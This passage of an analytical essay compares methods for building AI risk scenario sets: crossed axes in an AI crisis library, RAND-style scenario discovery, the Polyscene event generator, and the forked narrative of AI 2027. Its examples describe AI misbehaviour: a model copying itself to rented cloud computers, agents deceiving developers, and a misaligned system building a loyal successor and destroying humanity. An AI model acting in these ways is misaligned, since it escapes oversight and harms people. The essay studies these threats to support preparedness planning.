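The transport experiments are the best support for the idea that the choice of scenarios can unintentionally bias decisions. They suggest that if AI agents do useful work in every scenario, readers will come to favour investing in agents, and no scenario will push them the other way. But the results may not carry over from transport to AI. Planners know a lot about how roads and ports behave, while many officials are still forming their first opinions about AI agents and might be easier to sway. The experiments also measured judgements about investments, not what companies and agencies later spent.

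The transport experts showed no general loss of confidence after working through several futures. This is a concern because people who become more aware of how much they don't know might be more likely to ask what the scenarios left out. If officials respond in the same way, a department that tests AI agents only against scenarios in which the agents behave well will probably come to favor the agents more without becoming more doubtful about the scenarios.

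## Ways of building scenario sets that show what was left out

People who finish a scenario set as confident as they started are unlikely to look for the futures it leaves out, so publishers need methods that make the gaps easy to see. At least four methods do this better than having a workshop vote for its favourite combinations. Planners still have to decide what may vary, but each method moves that decision to a different part of the process.

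### Crossing every combination of declared axes

The most direct method is to declare the axes before writing any stories, then write one story for every combination. Mengesha and colleagues built their library of AI crises this way. They declared six axes, each with two ends:

- concentration: whether few or many have the AI capability
- harm type: whether the harm is tangible
- self-improvement: whether AI has begun to improve itself
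- autonomy: whether AI takes the decisive action alone or a person approves it
- intent: whether anyone meant the outcome to happen
- legitimacy: whether the actor was authorised to use AI for that purpose

They then gave each of their four threat classes three of the six axes.

| Threat class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concentration; harm type; self-improvement |
| Power concentration | Intent; legitimacy; autonomy |
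| AI and biological threats | Intent; legitimacy; concentration |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intent; concentration; autonomy |

Three axes with two ends each make eight combinations, so four classes should give 32 scenarios. The paper mentions 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to have no story. In a class with all eight combinations, no two axes can be correlated. For instance, two of the four loss-of-control scenarios with concentrated AI would involve tangible harm.

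The team then rated government capabilities against the scenarios. In one of the paper's examples, an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. To rate the capability to cut off computing power, a rater would ask whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could use it in time without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater would then score how much the capability would help and how much damage it would do, each from 1 to 3. Raters have to give their reasons before their scores.

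This takes a lot of time. Rating 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios means 1,820 pairings for each rater. The team ran out of person-hours after rating 13 capabilities, at most twice each. Crossing all six axes in every class would give 256 scenarios and 16,640 pairings.

In the partial ratings, the number of capabilities essential to a response varied about as much within a threat class as between classes. Responses to some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, while the response to a power-concentration scenario called "Winning the AGI Race" needed none. Mengesha and colleagues infer that planners should pay more attention to the axes than to the class labels. That may be right, but each combination has only one story, so a difference between two stories could come from an axis or from any other detail. The team also chose the most severe scenario whenever several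 fitted the same combination, so the library leans towards disasters.

The labels still seem to matter for preparation. The gap between the response the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for power concentration, compared with 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyberattacks.

The team checked the library against the UK's five worlds by coding whether each crisis could happen in each world as written, in a weaker form, or not at all. Every crisis fitted at least two worlds. Most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn, where most of the library's crises could not happen. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the capabilities needed for these crises are no-regret under the government's own view of the future. This stretches the term, because a capability that is useful in two worlds could be a waste of money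 in the other three. The exercise is more useful for pairing the two sets. A department could take a world from GO-Science and a crisis from the library, and ask whether it could cope with that crisis in that world.

The six axes leave out alignment difficulty, which would affect the response as well as prevention. A government could restart a model whose fault can be fixed within weeks, but might have to keep a model off permanently if its fault can't be fixed. Adding the axis would double the loss-of-control class from eight stories to 16.

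The authors still chose what to vary, first when they picked the threat classes and again when they gave each class its axes. They acknowledge that "a different team would draw a different space". But a reader can find what they left out by checking a list of six items, while a reader of the World Economic Forum's sets has to read every story and work out what they all assume.

### Letting a model find the axes

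In scenario discovery, analysts start with a policy and look for the conditions in which it fails. Those conditions become the scenario. Lempert developed the procedure with colleagues at RAND and describes it in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (2012).

The people involved in a decision first agree on a proposed policy, its goals and the factors they are unsure about. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and record whether the policy meets its goals in each run. Next, an algorithm searches for a few conditions that best predict failure. The planners use those conditions to revise the policy, then test it again. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, they repeat the cycle until they settle on a robust strategy.

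The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method. It begins with all the runs and peels away slices in which the policy mostly succeeds, leaving smaller and smaller regions with a higher share of failures. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, calls these regions "boxes" and judges them by three measures:

- Density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures.
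- Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box.
- Interpretability is how easily people can understand the box, and it falls as the number of conditions rises.

Improving one measure often worsens another, so the planners have to choose the balance.

In an invented example, a ministry plans to let AI agents approve payments, with staff checking a small sample. It is unsure about four things, each with two possible values, which makes 16 cases. A simple model adds risk points: 3 if alignment is hard, 2 if the agents are highly capable and so handle larger payments, 1 if a single company supplies them all, and 1 if the staff are poorly trained. The plan fails if the total is 5 or more, which happens in five of the 16 cases.

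| Conditions | Cases | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5 | 31% | 100% |
| Alignment hard | 8 | 5 | 63% | 100% |
| Alignment hard, agents highly capable | 4 | 4 | 100% | 80% |
| Agents highly capable, staff poorly trained | 4 | 2 | 50% | 40% |

The third row would make a good scenario, because the plan always fails there and the row takes only two conditions to describe. It misses one failure, in which alignment is hard, a single company supplies weaker agents and the staff are poorly trained. The last row is close to the worst quadrant of the World Economic Forum's jobs matrix, where AI advances quickly and workers aren't ready. That row includes only two of the five failures and doesn't show that alignment caused them.

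If the ministry's analysts had left alignment out of the model, assuming without noticing that it was easy, eight cases would remain and the highest possible total would be 4. The plan would never fail, so the algorithm would have nothing to find. Planners can use scenario discovery to learn which factors in a model matter most, but not to find a factor that the modellers left out.

When the model is good, the results can be surprising. In Lempert's example, about American research into low-carbon energy, analysts varied the cost and performance of eight technologies, using three levels for nuclear power and two for each of the others, which made 3 × 2⁷ = 384 runs. They wanted to know which combinations would make it very expensive for the United States to help limit atmospheric greenhouse gases to 550 parts per million. Lempert's reported densities and coverages imply that it was very expensive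 in about 77 of the runs.

| Technologies that make too little progress | Runs | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 192 | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 96 | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 48 | 94% | 58% |

Lempert presents the middle row as the scenario. Wind, solar and nuclear power turned out to matter less, although a workshop choosing two axes for the future of clean energy might well have started with them.

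The method also lets people postpone arguments about probability. A water agency in southern California tested its long-range plan in 200 runs and found that it risked shortages only if three things happened together: less rain, less of that rain reaching the groundwater, and a recycling programme that missed its targets. Extra investment in efficiency looked worthwhile if the chance of that combination was above 25 percent, and the best estimate was 30 percent. The agency had to estimate the probability of only one scenario, and it did so after it knew why the number mattered. Some participants were deeply sceptical about climate change, but Lempert writes that they could discuss how to respond to a dry future without first agreeing that it was coming.

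Scenario discovery may also make it harder for opponents to dismiss the choice of scenarios as biased. When the US Congress was debating terrorism insurance, one analysis used the method to find the conditions under which a proposed law would fail to save taxpayers money. An editorial against the law called the analysis "insidious" but didn't question its choice of scenarios.

The biggest drawback is the need for a model. Energy and water planners have spent decades building and testing theirs, but nobody has a similarly tested model of how AI agents that hide their faults would behave inside a benefits office. Analysts could still use a rough model with wide ranges for the unknowns, and it might show that a policy depends heavily on one of them. But the 3 points for hard alignment in the invented example are a guess, and running the model a thousand times wouldn't make that guess more accurate.

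The scenarios also depend on the policy under test, so another department with another policy would need its own set, whereas GO-Science published one set for the whole government. Lempert acknowledges this problem and notes that some organisations that provide scenarios can't discuss policy at all, as was the case for the UN climate panel when it produced its emissions scenarios. He also says that researchers still need to test many of the method's claimed benefits more rigorously, because much of the evidence comes from watching particular applications succeed or fail.

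### One scenario for every reachable outcome

Polyscene, the program by Abdelwahed and colleagues, generates chains of events. The analyst describes the starting situation, the actors and their goals, and the actions they can take, including what has to be true before each action and what it changes. The analyst also picks the drivers, such as whether two countries are at war, and limits the number of events in a chain.

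The program then looks for stories that pass four tests. Every action has to serve its actor's aims or respond to someone else's action. The story can't contradict itself. Something the organisation cares about has to end up different from how it began. And the final values of the drivers have to differ from what the organisation expects. The program doesn't rank these stories by likelihood.

Diversity here means the number of distinct endings, or combinations of final driver values, so two stories that reach the same ending by different routes count as one. This is a serious limitation for AI. A company might lose control after skipping its safety work, or after years of careful work. These two stories have the same ending, so the program would keep only one of them unless the analyst had made safety effort a driver, even though they could call for completely different policy responses.

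The tests so far have covered wars and shipping routes, not AI. In the war test, the scenarios included the three wars that broke out and two that didn't, one between Iran and Ukraine and one between Russia and the United States. The program left the other ten pairs of countries at peace, and none of them fought. Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would have included all three real wars only about 2 percent of the time. But Abdelwahed and colleagues chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, so the result doesn't count as a successful forecast. They present the comparison as an illustration, not as a separate test.

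The shipping results show why it isn't enough for a scenario to match the real ending. In the program's version of the Red Sea diversion, ships sailed around Africa because the canal was blocked until the authorities cleared it, whereas the real ships were avoiding attacks. A company that prepared for the program's version might have planned for a short delay and then faced one that lasted years.

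The limit on events also removes outcomes. The war test gave five endings with a limit of four events, and 11 with a limit of seven. The war between Russia and Ukraine overlapped with the one between Iran and the United States in June 2025, but stories with five events were too short to include both. Longer stories need more computing time and memory.

The program can use only the actions that people have described to it. During a drought in Panama, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by train. The analysts' list of actions didn't include trains, so the program routed the ships around the tip of South America. Similarly, if a model of AI companies didn't allow any system to deceive its developer, no scenario would include that deception, however many endings the program found.

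Polyscene therefore replaces the choice of axes with a choice of which drivers and possible actions to list. Both lists are written down, and the analyst can add to them and run the program again. But a missing action is much harder to notice than a missing axis. Few ministers would read through the war test's 65 types of diplomatic and military action to check whether something was missing.

The rule that every ending must differ from what the organisation expects stops a complacent organisation from getting back only its own forecast, but it also removes the expected future from the set. A ministry that expected its AI agents to behave well, and made their behaviour the only driver, would get only stories in which they behaved badly. It would have to add the expected future before comparing policies.

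### One long story with a fork

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, follows a single path in great detail until the autumn of 2027. By then, the leading American company relies on an AI system for most of its research, and its staff have found evidence that the system is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

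In one ending, the committee carries on, the system designs a successor loyal to the system itself, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down, brings in outside researchers and shuts down the suspect system. It then builds new systems whose reasoning people can read and which turn out to be aligned. Even this better ending has a serious problem with concentrated power, because a small committee controls superintelligence.

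The fork makes the two endings easy to compare because they share a company, rivals and technology up to a single decision. It also addresses how the future changes if people act differently, the kind of question Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to answer.

But the fork in *AI 2027* varies what people do about alignment, not how hard alignment is. Both endings fit a world in which alignment is too hard for a company in a hurry but manageable with a few months of serious effort. *Take-off*, the scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, varies the difficulty instead, with developers who are equally careless in both endings but lucky in only one. *AI 2027* could vary the difficulty too by adding a third ending, in which the company slows down, does the same work and still fails. Without that ending, readers may conclude that slowing down is enough.

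Up to the fork, the story has only one speed of AI progress, one leading company and one close Chinese rival. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. This made the story's dates look too early, but because the story had no axis for speed, readers couldn't see how three more years of safety research would change either ending. The group had to write a new scenario in 2026 to vary the number of close American rivals, which the first story also held constant.

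A common criticism of *AI 2027* is that a story can be implausible even if each of its steps is plausible. If a story needs 20 independent steps and each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 1 percent. Lempert writes that adding detail to a scenario can make it more relevant to its readers, but also makes it less likely and less representative of the other futures they might face. Readers can easily miss the drop in likelihood because of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone.

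Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps gives the chance of one path, which may be far lower than the chance of its ending. A low result is a good reason not to treat the story as a forecast of exact events, but a weaker objection to its endings. Many other paths could lead to the same place. A different company could be in the lead, or the crucial decision could come in 2031, and people could still lose control of AI. The steps also aren't independent, since a company that automates its research is more likely to have several of the later problems too.

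The criticism is strongest for the steps an ending depends on. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, researchers must find the misalignment in time, the committee must listen to them, and a few months of work must produce a method that keeps working in much more capable systems. If any of these fails, slowing down may not save anyone. A reader can find such steps by removing them one at a time and checking whether the ending still follows, but the two published endings don't include this check.
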